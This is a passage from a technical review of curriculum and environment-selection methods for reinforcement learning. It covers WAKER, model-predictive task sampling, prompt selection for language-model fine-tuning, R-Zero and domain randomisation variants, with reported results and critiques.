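| Only the hardest environment | 0.240 | 0.041 | 543 | 223 |

WAKER-M did better than domain randomisation on 13 of the 14 tasks, all except making the hopping robot stand still. It did better than WAKER-R on 12 tasks.

Training only on the hardest environment gave the worst result on nearly every task, though it gave the best result for flipping the walking robot. The poor results fit the theory, which requires a low error in every environment. Gradual expansion performed similarly to domain randomisation throughout, which isn't surprising, since it delays some environments without favouring difficult ones.

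The gains were much larger for pushing blocks than for walking, probably in part because of how the simulator generates random environments. It picks an arena size from 0 to 4, then a number of blocks from 0 up to that size. Domain randomisation therefore spends about 46% of its episodes in arenas with no blocks to push, and only 13% in arenas with three or four.

A fixed distribution with fewer empty arenas might have closed some of the gap. The expert's distribution put four blocks in at least 80% of episodes and reached only 0.482 on sorting. Rigter and colleagues take this as evidence that good curricula are hard to design by hand, but they didn't test a less extreme distribution, such as equal shares of each number of blocks. On terrain, where the random draws had no such flaw, the expert's distribution did about as well as WAKER-M.

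The differences on block sorting are large compared with the standard deviation between seeds, which was 0.09 for WAKER-M and 0.12 for domain randomisation. Rigter and colleagues chose WAKER's temperature based on results from this task, which may have inflated the 0.711 result slightly. They used the same temperature in the other three worlds, so that choice can't explain the gains there.

Both variants were significantly better than domain randomisation when results were pooled over all 14 tasks. However, tasks in the same world share the same five world models, so the 14 results are not fully independent.

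The gains in the worst environments came with little loss in average performance. WAKER-M raised the average sorting score over all 100 test environments from 0.929 to 0.973. It fell behind domain randomisation on five of the eight terrain tasks, by less than 2% on four and by 8% on standing with the hopping robot.

The world models also improved as the theory predicts. Rigter and colleagues compared predicted images with real ones and averaged the error over the worst 10% of episodes. This error was generally lower with WAKER, and the difference was largest in the block-pushing worlds, where the policies had improved most.

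WAKER-M also helped in most environments outside the training range. With one more block than the agent had seen in training, the average score over the pushing and sorting tasks was 0.530, compared with 0.329 for domain randomisation. On terrain with sharper peaks, the walking robot's average return was 660 with WAKER-M and 603 with domain randomisation. The hopping robot did no better on stairs with WAKER-M.

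### Dependence on exploration

Choosing the right environment doesn't help much if the agent does nothing informative there. When Rigter and colleagues replaced Plan2Explore with random actions, the score for block sorting in the worst environments was 0.007 with WAKER-M and 0.000 with domain randomisation. The walking robot's return fell to 244 and 224 respectively, and the hopping robot learned nothing useful under any selection method. In Car Clean Up, random actions moved the blocks often enough for WAKER-M to keep an advantage, scoring 0.433 against 0.337 for domain randomisation. They list this dependence on exploration as a limitation, particularly for more complex worlds.

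They also trained a single model on both Terrain Walker and Clean Up, with WAKER choosing the world as well as θ. WAKER still did better than domain randomisation, but only after they normalised the scores separately within each world, because the ensemble's disagreement was on a different scale in each. A developer who pools very different simulators can't assume that the highest raw score marks the least accurate predictions.

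Another limitation is that WAKER keeps a separate score for each environment it has visited, so the score for one hill doesn't affect the score for a similar one. Rigter and colleagues suggest learning a function that estimates uncertainty across the whole parameter space.

### Later work on what to measure

Later studies disagree on whether a large error or a falling error is the better signal. *World Action Verifier* (2026) compared ways of choosing individual transitions for training a world model. Choosing by learning progress tended to select transitions the model already predicted well, and it reduced prediction error less than choosing transitions where the world model disagreed with a separate video model. This agrees with WAKER-M's advantage over WAKER-R, though it concerns single transitions. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) instead rewards an agent for improvement in the model's prediction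 error, to distinguish errors that training can reduce from those it can't. WAKER's four worlds were a weak test of the benefit of making this distinction, since none was designed to include much randomness.

*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds most directly on WAKER. Its method, MIST-WM, uses a newer world model, an ensemble of five and 30% random draws. It rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and sets the temperature to 0.1, so the environment with the highest score is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as the one with the lowest. Under WAKER-M, an environment two standard deviations above the mean is only about 55 times as likely to be chosen as one that is two standard deviations below it.

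Feng and colleagues also add the model's error in predicting rewards to the score. This directs training towards what matters for the task, but unlike WAKER, their method can't work before a reward is known. When they replaced the curriculum with a random order, performance fell more on new tasks than on single-task learning. They changed the whole curriculum at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from ensemble disagreement.

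Their study gives more evidence that exploration matters. They measured how well the models' latent states encoded physical properties of a robot's surroundings, such as the mass of a cube. The average R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.31 with random actions, 0.45 with Plan2Explore and 0.78 with MIST-WM, which learns actions that reveal such properties, for example lifting cubes of different weights. Plan2Explore is therefore not the best available exploration method to combine with a method like WAKER.

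*TRACED* uses model error in a setting where the reward is known. It adds the average error of a learned model's next-state predictions to a critic-based estimate of regret. Without the error term, agents solved 60% of attempts at unfamiliar mazes. At the standard weight they solved 70%, and at 100 times that weight only 7%. The gain from 60% to 70% is uncertain, because there were only five seeds and the 60% figure has a standard error of 10 points, but the drop to 7% is clear. An agent can't necessarily learn to reach the goal in a maze just because its next states are hard to predict.

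Wider coverage can also fail to make a model more useful. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) argues that new data far from the existing data may form islands that are hard for the model to connect to the rest. Its method seeks episodes that are informative about the effects of actions. With 500 new episodes of this kind, its model matched one trained on 300,000 expert episodes. WAKER-M could create such islands if it moved straight to extreme environments, although its random draws supply some of the data in between.

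*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) suggests a drawback of finishing data collection before the task is known. In a simple maze, an agent that kept collecting data as it learned could correct its model where the model predicted high rewards, which was also where its policy was likely to go. It then met no unfamiliar states when tested. WAKER does not allow this correction, because its task policies train after exploration has ended. Rigter and colleagues propose fine-tuning on the specific task as a next step.

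### Training inside the model, and real robots

*Imagined Autocurricula* trains a world model on a fixed set of recorded video-game episodes, freezes it, and uses it as the simulator. A curriculum then selects the starting state and length of each imagined episode, using a score based on the critic's errors. Across seven games and three seeds, this did better than random imagined episodes every time. In the game Jumper, for example, the return was 5.78 compared with 4.11. But the score doesn't measure whether the model is accurate. An imagined episode could rank highly because the model has predicted something impossible, and with no new data, nothing would correct the mistake.

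On real robots, a developer usually can't set θ at will, but can still choose where to collect data. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes choosing data to reduce the world model's uncertainty as ideal, but rejects this approach because uncertainty estimates from a video model that keeps changing can be unstable, frequent updates are resource-intensive, and a drifting signal makes the robot harder to monitor safely. Instead, PlayWorld has the robot try a wide variety of behaviours.

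*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) uses both human operators and reinforcement learning to find errors in a world model. Operators wearing virtual-reality headsets explore the model, look for situations it predicts badly, and collect more real data in those situations. Reinforcement learning then finds policies that earn artificially high returns by exploiting mistakes in the world model or the reward model. The humanoid robot in the study went through seven rounds of targeted data collection and retraining.

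## Predicting an agent's success in tasks it has not tried

Unlike WAKER, a model that takes the environment parameters θ as input can rate hills the agent has never climbed by generalising from similar hills it has climbed. Several methods train a small model of this kind on the agent's past results, then use it to screen candidate environments, or candidate questions for a language model, without running the agent on them.

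### A model of the agent's results

Model Predictive Task Sampling (MPTS) first appeared as a preprint in 2025. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, designed it to train agents mainly in the environments where they do worst. The usual way to find those environments is to run the agent in more of them than necessary, say twice as many, and discard the easier half. MPTS replaces the extra runs with predictions:

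1. Train the agent in a batch of B environments. For each one, record its parameters θ and the loss ℓ, which is the negative of the agent's return.
2. Update the predictor on these pairs. An encoder network summarises the results as a probability distribution q over a short list of numbers, z, which represents what the agent can currently do. A decoder network takes z and θ and gives a distribution for ℓ. Training maximises E_q[Σᵢ log p(ℓᵢ | θᵢ, z)] − β·KL(q_new ‖ q_old). The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second keeps the summary from changing abruptly between batches.
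3. Draw a larger pool of random candidates. For each one, draw z and ℓ several times and calculate the mean m(θ) and standard deviation σ(θ) of the predicted loss.
4. Train next in the B candidates with the highest a·m(θ) + b·σ(θ), where the constants a and b weight difficulty and uncertainty.

The predictor learns from episodes already run to train the agent, so MPTS needs no extra simulation. Its σ is a rougher measure than ensemble disagreement, because each draw of ℓ also includes any predicted chance variation within one environment.

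Because the rule also rewards expected difficulty, it can favour impossible environments. In the earlier table of mazes, the three critics' predicted chance of failure averaged 0.40 for the unfamiliar layout, with a standard deviation of 0.24, and 0.99 for the walled-off maze, with a standard deviation below 0.01. With equal weights, the rule would select the walled-off maze. It would select the unfamiliar layout only if b were more than about 2.5 times a.

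The agent also changes after every batch, so the predictor always describes a slightly outdated agent. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learning rate is small enough, an update probably leaves the order of difficulty among K environments unchanged. However, the permitted rate is proportional to the smallest gap between any two losses. If 64 losses were spread at random over a range, the smallest gap would average about 1/4,000 of that range, so the guarantee covers only very small updates. In practice, a selector can tolerate some swaps between environments of similar difficulty.

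Wang and colleagues tested MPTS's predictions on a simulated robot arm and a simulated spacecraft that had to land with varying engine strength. The correlation between predicted and actual loss stayed near 0.4 for the arm. For the lander, it peaked above 0.6 and then settled near 0.3. They attribute the decline to convergence, since a trained agent's results vary less between environments. They calculated the correlation only within the chosen batch, where losses span a narrower range than in the whole pool, so the figures probably understate how well the model ranks the pool.

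Even so, over ten runs, MPTS beat uniform sampling by more than 20% on the worst tenth of landing conditions (CVaR) without lowering the average return. On the same task, running the agent in twice as many environments and keeping the harder half did worse than uniform sampling on both measures. Wang and colleagues suggest that such methods do worse when they often pick unsolvable environments, and that the uncertainty term protects MPTS from this. They also tested the selection rule on a simpler problem, learning to fit sine curves from a few points. Giving more weight to uncertainty lowered the average error, but removing the difficulty term made results worse.

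### Why the choices need to be diverse

Screening more candidates can make the results worse, even though each prediction takes little compute. In *Fast and Robust* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the performance of MPTS on a simulated walking robot collapsed when it selected from a pool eight times the size of the batch. The chosen environments had bunched together in a narrow range of θ.

Picking the environments with the highest scores can leave the agent training on near-copies of one environment. Suppose the score varies smoothly with the environment parameters θ and has one peak. As the pool grows, more candidates fall close to the peak, until there are enough to fill the whole batch. An error in the predictor can make this worse by putting the peak in the wrong place.

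Their method, posterior and diversity task sampling (PDTS), makes two changes. It draws z only once per batch and predicts every candidate's loss from that draw. Each draw is one plausible account of where the agent is weak, so the location of the peak varies from batch to batch when the predictor is uncertain and stays put when it is confident. This also removes the need to set a and b. The second change is to choose the batch as a whole, maximising

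Σᵢ ℓ̂ᵢ + c · Σᵢⱼ ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖²,

where ℓ̂ᵢ is the predicted loss of environment i and c sets the value of diversity. Finding the best batch exactly is computationally intractable, so PDTS uses an approximate search. With these changes it could screen pools 64 times the size of the batch.

The squared distance is an imperfect measure of diversity because, for a single parameter such as engine strength, the total distance is largest when half the batch is at each end of the range and none is in between. Any variety in the middle therefore has to come from the loss term and the random draw of z.

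On three robot-control tasks with seven seeds each, PDTS beat uniform sampling by more than 8% in the worst tenth of environments, and by 73% on the lander. These percentages depend on where the scoring scale puts zero, so they can't be compared reliably between tasks. PDTS matched uniform sampling's best average return in fewer steps, 2.4 times faster when pushing an object and 1.3 times faster on the lander. It also had the best worst-case results on two tasks where the robot relied on camera images.

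PDTS's advantage over MPTS is less certain. Qu and colleagues compared the two on a simulated running robot with varying body shape or mass, measuring the average return over the worst 5% of cases. PDTS scored 993 and 1,296, against 945 and 1,209 for MPTS and 847 and 1,118 for the underlying learning algorithm. The standard errors for PDTS and MPTS were between 26 and 45, so both gaps are less than one and a half standard errors. PDTS's lead over the underlying algorithm is much clearer.

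Both methods assume that an agent will get similar results in environments with similar parameters. A single extra wall can make a maze impossible to solve, so they suit parameters such as engine strength or friction better than maze layouts.

### Inferring success from shared skills

Two environments can have different parameters but require the same skill. *Automating Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning using a Skill-Based Bayesian Network* (Hsiao, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses these shared skills to predict an agent's success in environments it has not tried. For example, an agent that can cross an empty room and open a door but fails when it meets a wall will probably fail in a room with both a wall and a door.

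The skill-environment Bayesian network connects features of the environment, hidden skill levels and observable goals. An expert specifies which skill levels each feature requires. For example, picking up a nearby key might require level 1 in both moving and picking up, while a distant key might require level 2 in moving. If the agent meets every requirement, it succeeds with probability 1 − λ, where λ is a small constant. Otherwise, it succeeds with probability λ. After each round of training, the algorithm finds the skill levels that best explain the recorded successes and failures, then calculates the agent's chance of success, P, in each candidate environment.

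The network doesn't select environments by uncertainty. Each environment's weight is

(P_now − P_before)²,

and the algorithm averages the normalised weights with the previous sampling probabilities. If the predicted chance of reaching the near key had risen from 0.14 to 0.70, and that of reaching the far key from 0.05 to 0.37, the near key would get about three times the weight. This is a measure of learning progress, like the score in TEACH, except that it extends to environments the agent has never tried. The square also gives weight to environments where predicted success has fallen, which could help against forgetting. The method keeps only the best-fitting estimate of each skill's distribution, so it can't distinguish a prediction based on hundreds of episodes from one based on three.

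Hsiao and colleagues compared the method with uniform sampling, a reversed curriculum and training on the target task alone. On a two-legged robot crossing rough ground, only their curriculum led to positive rewards within 3.5 million steps, though its results varied the most between runs. They attributed this variation to the approximate search needed when there are too many feature combinations to score. For a robot arm opening a door heavier than any in training, the reward was 240 with the curriculum and 150 without one. In a small grid world, every method eventually did well, but policies trained with the curriculum transferred better to a larger grid, succeeding in 93% of attempts compared with 82% for those trained without one.

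The main drawback is that an expert must list the skills, and a missing skill would make the predictions systematically wrong. A language model might be able to write the list. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used one to extract 72 core abilities from recorded attempts in 200 environments, then selected 30 environments that together covered all the abilities. They used the abilities to avoid redundant environments and did not predict success.

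### Prompts that give a language model nothing to learn

A language model that learns mathematics by reinforcement learning also needs someone or something to choose its tasks, which are now prompts. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has no critic. It samples k answers to a prompt, gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0, and calculates how much to reinforce answer i as

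Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the k rewards) / (standard deviation of the k rewards).

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the prompt contributes nothing to the update, although generating the answers took just as much computation.

If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the chance that k answers include both correct and wrong ones is 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ. For eight answers, this is 99% at p = 0.5, 57% at p = 0.1 and 8% at p = 0.01. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows that this chance and three other measures of the training signal, including the number of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, all peak at p = 0.5. These measures describe the strength of the signal from one prompt, not how much the model improves on new problems. The chance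 of a mixture is close to learnability, p(1 − p), which the method Sampling for Learnability applies to simulated environments.

The direct way to find prompts with varied rewards is dynamic sampling, which generates several answers to each prompt in a large pool and discards the prompts whose answers all receive the same reward. It works, but most of its computation can go to discarded answers.

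### Predicting the success rate

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, adapted MPTS to avoid those wasted answers. Their method, Model Predictive Prompt Selection (MoPPS), replaces the neural predictor with a running tally for each prompt. The success rate p has a Beta(α, β) distribution, which starts at α = β = 1, so every rate is equally likely. After the model gives s correct answers out of k, the update is

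α ← λα + (1 − λ) + s,
β ← λβ + (1 − λ) + k − s,

where λ, between 0 and 1, makes old results count for less as the model improves. To build a batch, MoPPS draws one random rate from each candidate's distribution and picks the prompts whose draws are closest to 0.5.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests for two sizes of model.

| Prompt selection | Accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters | Answers generated | Accuracy, 7 billion parameters | Answers generated |
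|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.2% | – | 55.0% | – |
| Uniform | 48.6% | 737,000 | 59.3% | 287,000 |
| Dynamic sampling | 52.0% | 2,933,000 | 62.4% | 1,147,000 |
| MoPPS | 51.8% | 737,000 | 62.2% | 287,000 |

MoPPS nearly matched dynamic sampling while generating a quarter as many answers, or 21% as many on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. It generated as many answers as uniform selection but achieved higher accuracy, or the same accuracy up to 1.8 times faster. Part of the gain in mathematics may have arisen because performance under uniform selection collapsed during training. On Countdown, MoPPS also raised accuracy from 62.3% to 69.1% when the trainer used PPO with a single answer per prompt. In that setup there are no groups of answers whose identical rewards could cause empty updates, so prompts of middling difficulty seem to help in some other way too.

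The rank correlation between predicted and measured success rates was above 0.5 and rose during training. When Qu and colleagues instead fixed the predictions in advance, by testing the original model on every prompt, accuracy was good at first but fell as the predictions went out of date. They also prove a bound on the prediction error, but it is weak. When applied repeatedly, it settles at ½ or more, and always guessing 0.5 would guarantee an error no larger than that.

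The tally has two weaknesses that later work tries to fix. First, it changes only when MoPPS selects the prompt. If the model fails all eight attempts early in training, a draw has only about a 1% chance of landing between 0.4 and 0.6, so MoPPS may rarely return to the prompt even after it becomes learnable. Second, results on one prompt don't affect the estimate for a similar one. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) raises both problems.

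*Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses one small model for all prompts, and matched dynamic sampling with 31–34% of its answers. In *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a Gaussian process predicted more accurately than a moving average or a linear model. *ThinkPrior* (2026) addresses the start of training, when a method that learns from past answers has none and must use computation on prompts that may give no signal. Testing every prompt beforehand took 60,000 extra answers for MoPPS and did not improve final accuracy.

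In *Prompt Replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) more simply reuse prompts whose last measured success rate was near one half. They report faster gains early in training, and warn that Qwen2.5-Math can respond to spurious rewards in ways that invalidate comparisons. Both models in the MoPPS table descend from Qwen2.5-Math, so results on other model families deserve more weight.

### An uncertain rate and a rate near one half

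Like the split of an ensemble's variance described earlier, the Beta distribution distinguishes a success rate known to be near one half from an unknown one. The table applies the distribution to five invented prompts, without discounting old results.

| Correct answers so far | Mean estimate of p | Standard deviation | Chance that a draw falls between 0.4 and 0.6 | Chance that eight new answers are mixed |
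|---|---|---|---|---|
| None attempted | 0.50 | 0.29 | 20% | 78% |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 47% | 96% |
| 40 of 80 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 93% | 99% |
| 1 of 8 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 7% | 73% |
| 10 of 80 | 0.13 | 0.04 | below 0.1% | 67% |

The first three prompts have the same mean, but MoPPS strongly favours the one with 80 answers. When the mean is already at the target, uncertainty makes a prompt less likely to be chosen, because a random draw is more likely to land far from the target. Uncertainty helps only prompts whose mean is far from one half, such as the one with a single success in eight attempts. Value disagreement sampling would do nearly the opposite and favour the untried prompt.

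*MaPP* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that selection methods based on a single estimate of p discard this information. It scores each prompt by the chance of mixed answers, averaged over the whole Beta distribution, as in the last column. This chance is a concave function of p (its graph bends downwards everywhere), so for a given mean, more uncertainty about p always lowers the average. The score is therefore "uncertainty-aware" in that, among prompts with the same mean, it favours those with less uncertainty.

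Ren and colleagues also use the distribution to correct the updates. For the same prompt and model, GRPO gives a correct answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only correct one of eight, but +1 if four of the eight are correct. Ren and colleagues replace this advantage with its expected value given the estimated success rate. Together, the two changes raised average accuracy by up to 2.45 points over the strongest alternative for the same number of answers.

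Avoiding uncertainty makes sense when the aim is a strong update from the next batch, but it means these methods gather little information about unfamiliar prompts.

### Rewarding a generator for split answers

A trainer can also have a second model write the prompts. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one language model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. There are no reference answers, so the most common of the solver's ten answers serves as the correct one. If p̂ is the share of answers that agree with it, the challenger's reward is

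1 − 2|p̂ − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The solver then trains on questions where between three and seven of its ten answers agree, and the two models take turns.

The reward measures how much the solver's answers disagree, not its true success rate or the uncertainty about that rate. If the solver gives the same wrong answer ten times, p̂ is 1, the challenger gets no reward and the question drops out, even though the solver may need to learn it. An ambiguous question can split the answers and get full reward. Huang and colleagues justify the reward with a lower bound, proportional to p(1−p), on how far the solver is from the best possible policy, but that bound uses the true success rate, which they can't observe.

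After three rounds without human data, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.9, close to the score of about 50.6 from training on human-labelled problems. With an untrained challenger, the score was 45.0, which suggests that rewarding split answers produced most of the gain. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 48.6 to 52.1 with an untrained challenger and to 53.7 with a trained one, so most of its gain came without that reward.

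The 4-billion-parameter model got worse in the fourth round, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first. One cause may be that the majority answers used for training became less accurate. When Huang and colleagues checked them with GPT-4o, 79% were correct in the first round and 63% in the third, because the majority was less reliable on harder questions. However, the smaller model began to decline when about 71% of its training answers were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also makes a model's outputs less varied.

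Other systems check answers against something outside the model. *Absolute Zero* (2025) trains one model to write and solve programming tasks, and checks the answers by running the code. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, it scored 52.7 on the mathematics tests with the 8-billion-parameter model, a point below R-Zero. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that answer questions with a search engine. The model that writes the questions receives a smaller reward for simple ones as the solver improves.

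## How uncertainty-based selection differs from domain randomisation

Random sampling did worse than WAKER and ActivePLR, but in both studies it drew from a range that contained many useless environments. Domain randomisation is much more competitive when the range is well chosen, and most robotics projects still rely on it.

### A fixed average and a moving one

Domain randomisation trains a policy to maximise its average return over a fixed distribution p of environment parameters. In the notation used so far, the objective given in *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of AI for robots, is

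max_φ E_{θ∼p}[J_θ(π_φ)],

where φ stands for the policy's weights. The distribution p is usually uniform between a lower and an upper limit that the developer sets for each parameter.

A selection method replaces p with a distribution p_t that depends on the state of the agent after t updates. If p_t picks steep hills three times as often as p does, they have three times as much influence on the next update.

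Changing how often each environment is drawn can change which policy scores higher. Suppose that 90% of random terrain is flat and 10% is steep. Policy A succeeds on 95% of flat terrain and 20% of steep terrain, while policy B succeeds on 90% and 60%. Under domain randomisation, A has a slightly higher average success rate, 87.5% against 87.0%. Under a selector that draws both kinds of terrain equally often, B's average is much higher, 75.0% against 57.5%. A is the right choice if the robot will spend 90% of its time on flat ground. But developers often randomise uniformly over a range for convenience, without knowing how often each setting will occur in use.

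The example assumes that no single policy is optimal on both terrains. If one were, it would be optimal for every distribution that includes both, and selection would affect only how quickly training finds it.

### What random sampling does well

Random sampling requires no scoring. If a replay method uses a quarter of its simulation steps for scoring, each remaining step must contribute a third more to the agent's learning to match random sampling.

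Domain randomisation also suits parallel simulation, since each copy of the simulator can draw its own parameters without waiting for the others. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes NVIDIA's robot simulator, reports training speeds of over 900,000 frames per second on a grasping task and over 1.6 million on opening a drawer, using 16,384 environments on eight graphics processors. Some properties, such as the scale of an object's mesh, can change only before the simulation starts. A developer can vary these at random across the copies, but a selector could not adjust them during a run.

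Domain randomisation also covers rare environments well. If some kind of environment makes up 0.1% of the range, the chance that 4,096 random draws all miss it is 0.999⁴⁰⁹⁶, or under 2%. This doesn't depend on any uncertainty estimate being right. A selector whose critics wrongly agree about slippery floors may stop choosing them, and so never collect the data that would correct the critics. Random sampling keeps choosing them at the same rate. WAKER makes 20% of its draws at random, which gives it some of this protection.

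### How many draws a useful environment takes

If a fraction f of the range is useful to the agent, finding a useful environment takes 1/f random draws on average. A 95% chance of finding at least one takes ln(0.05)/ln(1 − f) draws, or roughly 3/f when f is small.

The share of useful environments can shrink quickly as the number of parameters grows, for example when an environment is useful only if every relevant parameter falls in the hardest quarter of its range.

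| Relevant parameters | Useful share f | Average draws per useful environment | Draws for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 6.25% | 16 | 47 |
| 4 | 0.39% | 256 | 766 |
| 8 | 0.0015% | 65,536 | about 196,000 |

Fast simulators shorten the wait for a useful environment, but useful environments remain just as rare. With eight relevant parameters, 16,384 parallel environments would produce a useful one about every four rounds of episodes. The agent would still learn from about 65,000 other episodes for each useful one, and those would dominate its updates.

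The table shows an extreme case. Most environments are partly useful, and practice with three hard parameters probably helps with the fourth. A developer can also remove much of the waste by narrowing the range, as the success of easy random terrain on the Go1 robot showed.

### Why a wide range can make a policy cautious

A policy that can't identify which environment it is in must behave the same way in all of them. If the floor might be icy, a robot that can't detect ice does best on average by always walking carefully, even though it could walk faster on most floors.

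*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three randomisation ranges for a walking robot. The error in forward speed was 0.345 metres per second with a narrow range, 0.265 with a wide one and 0.201 with one tuned for the robot. The errors in sideways speed and turning were about the same with all three. Too wide a range therefore made forward speed less accurate on this robot, though not by as much as too narrow a range.

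Training on a wide range of settings did much worse in a pendulum experiment in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026). A second simulator, with a hidden mass and length, stood in for the real pendulum. The agent could either train on a range of settings or first use test runs to estimate the hidden values.

| Training settings | Test runs used | Average return |
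|---|---|---|
| Default guess | 0 | −771 |
| Full plausible range, which includes the true values | 0 | −749 |
| Estimated values | 10 | −344 |
| Estimated values | 50 | −337 |

Including the true mass and length in the randomisation range hardly helped. Only about one random draw in 60 from the full range is within 10% of both values. If training episodes lasted 200 steps, as the test episodes did, the 75,000 training steps would include about six such draws. Rizvi and Tomar accept that longer training might have narrowed the gap. They also stress that their simulator could reproduce the target exactly once it had the right mass and length. A real robot has friction and delays that no simulator setting matches, so random variation may be more valuable there.

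A policy with memory can avoid some of the caution by inferring from its recent experience which environment it is in. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, describes a four-legged robot that adapts in this way within a fraction of a second.

Selecting uncertain environments doesn't remove the problem. If the selector favours environments at the extremes of a wide range, a policy that can't recognise them may become even more cautious in the others.

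### Widening the range when the agent succeeds

*Automatic domain randomisation* keeps random sampling but lets the range grow. OpenAI introduced it in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Training starts with a single environment based on measurements of the real robot. The algorithm then adjusts the limits of each parameter separately:

1. Choose one parameter at random and fix it at its current lower or upper limit. Draw the others from their current ranges.
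2. Run the agent and record how well it does.
3. When there are enough results for that limit, average them. If the average is above a high threshold, move the limit outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move the limit inwards.

In the remaining episodes, the algorithm draws every parameter from its current range. The agent also trains on the test episodes.

The method adjusts the range according to the agent's measured performance at its edge, so it needs no estimate of uncertainty. The range also tends to stop growing before it reaches impossible settings, because the agent fails as the limit approaches them. The method still samples uniformly within the range, which protects against forgetting but uses many episodes on the easy settings in the middle. Because each test fixes only one parameter at its limit, the range can come to include combinations of extremes that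 the agent has rarely or never attempted.

OpenAI had another reason to make the range as wide as possible. It hypothesised that a network with memory can't store a separate solution for every environment, so enough variety would force it to learn how to adapt.

### Searching for unfamiliar behaviour

*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) keeps the range fixed and learns where to sample within it. (Both methods are often shortened to ADR.) Active Domain Randomization uses a *discriminator*, a network that estimates whether an episode came from a randomised environment or from a reference environment with default settings.

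Several small sampling policies each propose a setting θ. The agent runs one episode there and another in the reference environment. A sampling policy's reward is

log D(randomised | episode),

where D is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct answer. The reward is therefore highest where the agent's behaviour differs most from its behaviour under default settings. The update rule also pushes the sampling policies apart, so that they don't all propose the same environment. The agent trains only on the randomised episodes, which means that half of all episodes serve purely for scoring.

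The first test was a simulated spacecraft landing with an engine strength between 8 and 20. The default was 13, and weaker engines made the task harder. The method sampled almost uniformly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until the agent had mastered them, and finally moved to weak ones. The agent did better than one trained by uniform sampling, but only with engines weaker than about 12, since every method solved the rest.

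Mehta and colleagues had first shown that sampling uniformly from a hand-picked range of weaker engines also improved results across the full range of engine strengths. Their method only approached the performance of this hand-picked sampling, so its advantage was that it found the hard region without anyone having to specify it.

The second task was pushing a puck, with two parameters for friction and damping. The puck slid after contact in only 25% of the training environments, and these were the hardest. Uncertainty-based selection favoured these environments, and it beat uniform sampling in all but one of the test regions outside the training range. The uniformly trained agent also lost some of what it had learned early in training.

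Mehta and colleagues trained five policies per method for a small robot arm with eight parameters, then tested each policy on the physical robot with 25 goals, giving 125 trials per method at each motor strength. Their method was at least as accurate as uniform sampling, and its results varied less. But five training runs give only a rough measure of variation, and the 125 trials are not independent because they share those five policies.

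Different behaviour is also an imperfect sign that an environment is worth training in. A spacecraft with a strong engine may follow an unusual path and still land perfectly. Mehta and colleagues expect these differences in behaviour to fade as the agent improves, but a change in physics can still affect how the agent behaves in a successful episode.

The method can also get stuck on nearly impossible environments. When the range of engine strengths started at 6 instead of 8, it concentrated on the weakest engines, where landing was almost impossible, and the agent trained badly. Uniform sampling would have run only about a seventh of its episodes below 8. Mehta and colleagues present the failure as a useful warning that the range is wrong, but a developer would need to notice it.

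They also reused the trained sampling policies and discriminator to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent generalised better than the first but learned the default environment more slowly. This suggests that much of what the sampler learns is which settings are hard for any agent, rather than which are useful to a particular agent at its current stage of training.

### Using critics to decide when to stop

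Uncertainty-Aware RL (UARL) is the intermediate method closest to uncertainty-based selection. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, designed it to judge whether a policy is ready for a real robot without trying it there. It works as follows:

1. Collect data in the ordinary simulator, and more data in an *outer* environment where one parameter varies slightly more.
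2. Train a policy and several critics. The critics learn to predict returns on the ordinary data, while an extra term penalises them for accurate predictions on the outer data.
3. Run the critics on a small dataset recorded in the target environment, and calculate the variance of their predictions.
4. If the variance is above a threshold, add the outer data to the ordinary data, widen the range by another step and repeat. Otherwise, deploy the policy.

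For critic i, let yᵢ be its target, the reward plus its own discounted prediction for the next state. The loss is

average of (Qᵢ − yᵢ)² on ordinary data + λ · average of exp(−(Qᵢ − yᵢ)²/2δ²) on outer data.

The second term is largest when the critic matches its target exactly. Danesh and colleagues adjust λ so that this term makes up about 10% of the total loss. The term is meant to make critics disagree just outside the range, where an ordinary ensemble might agree by accident. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because it pushes each critic away from its own target rather than from the other critics, so two critics could miss in the same direction and still agree.

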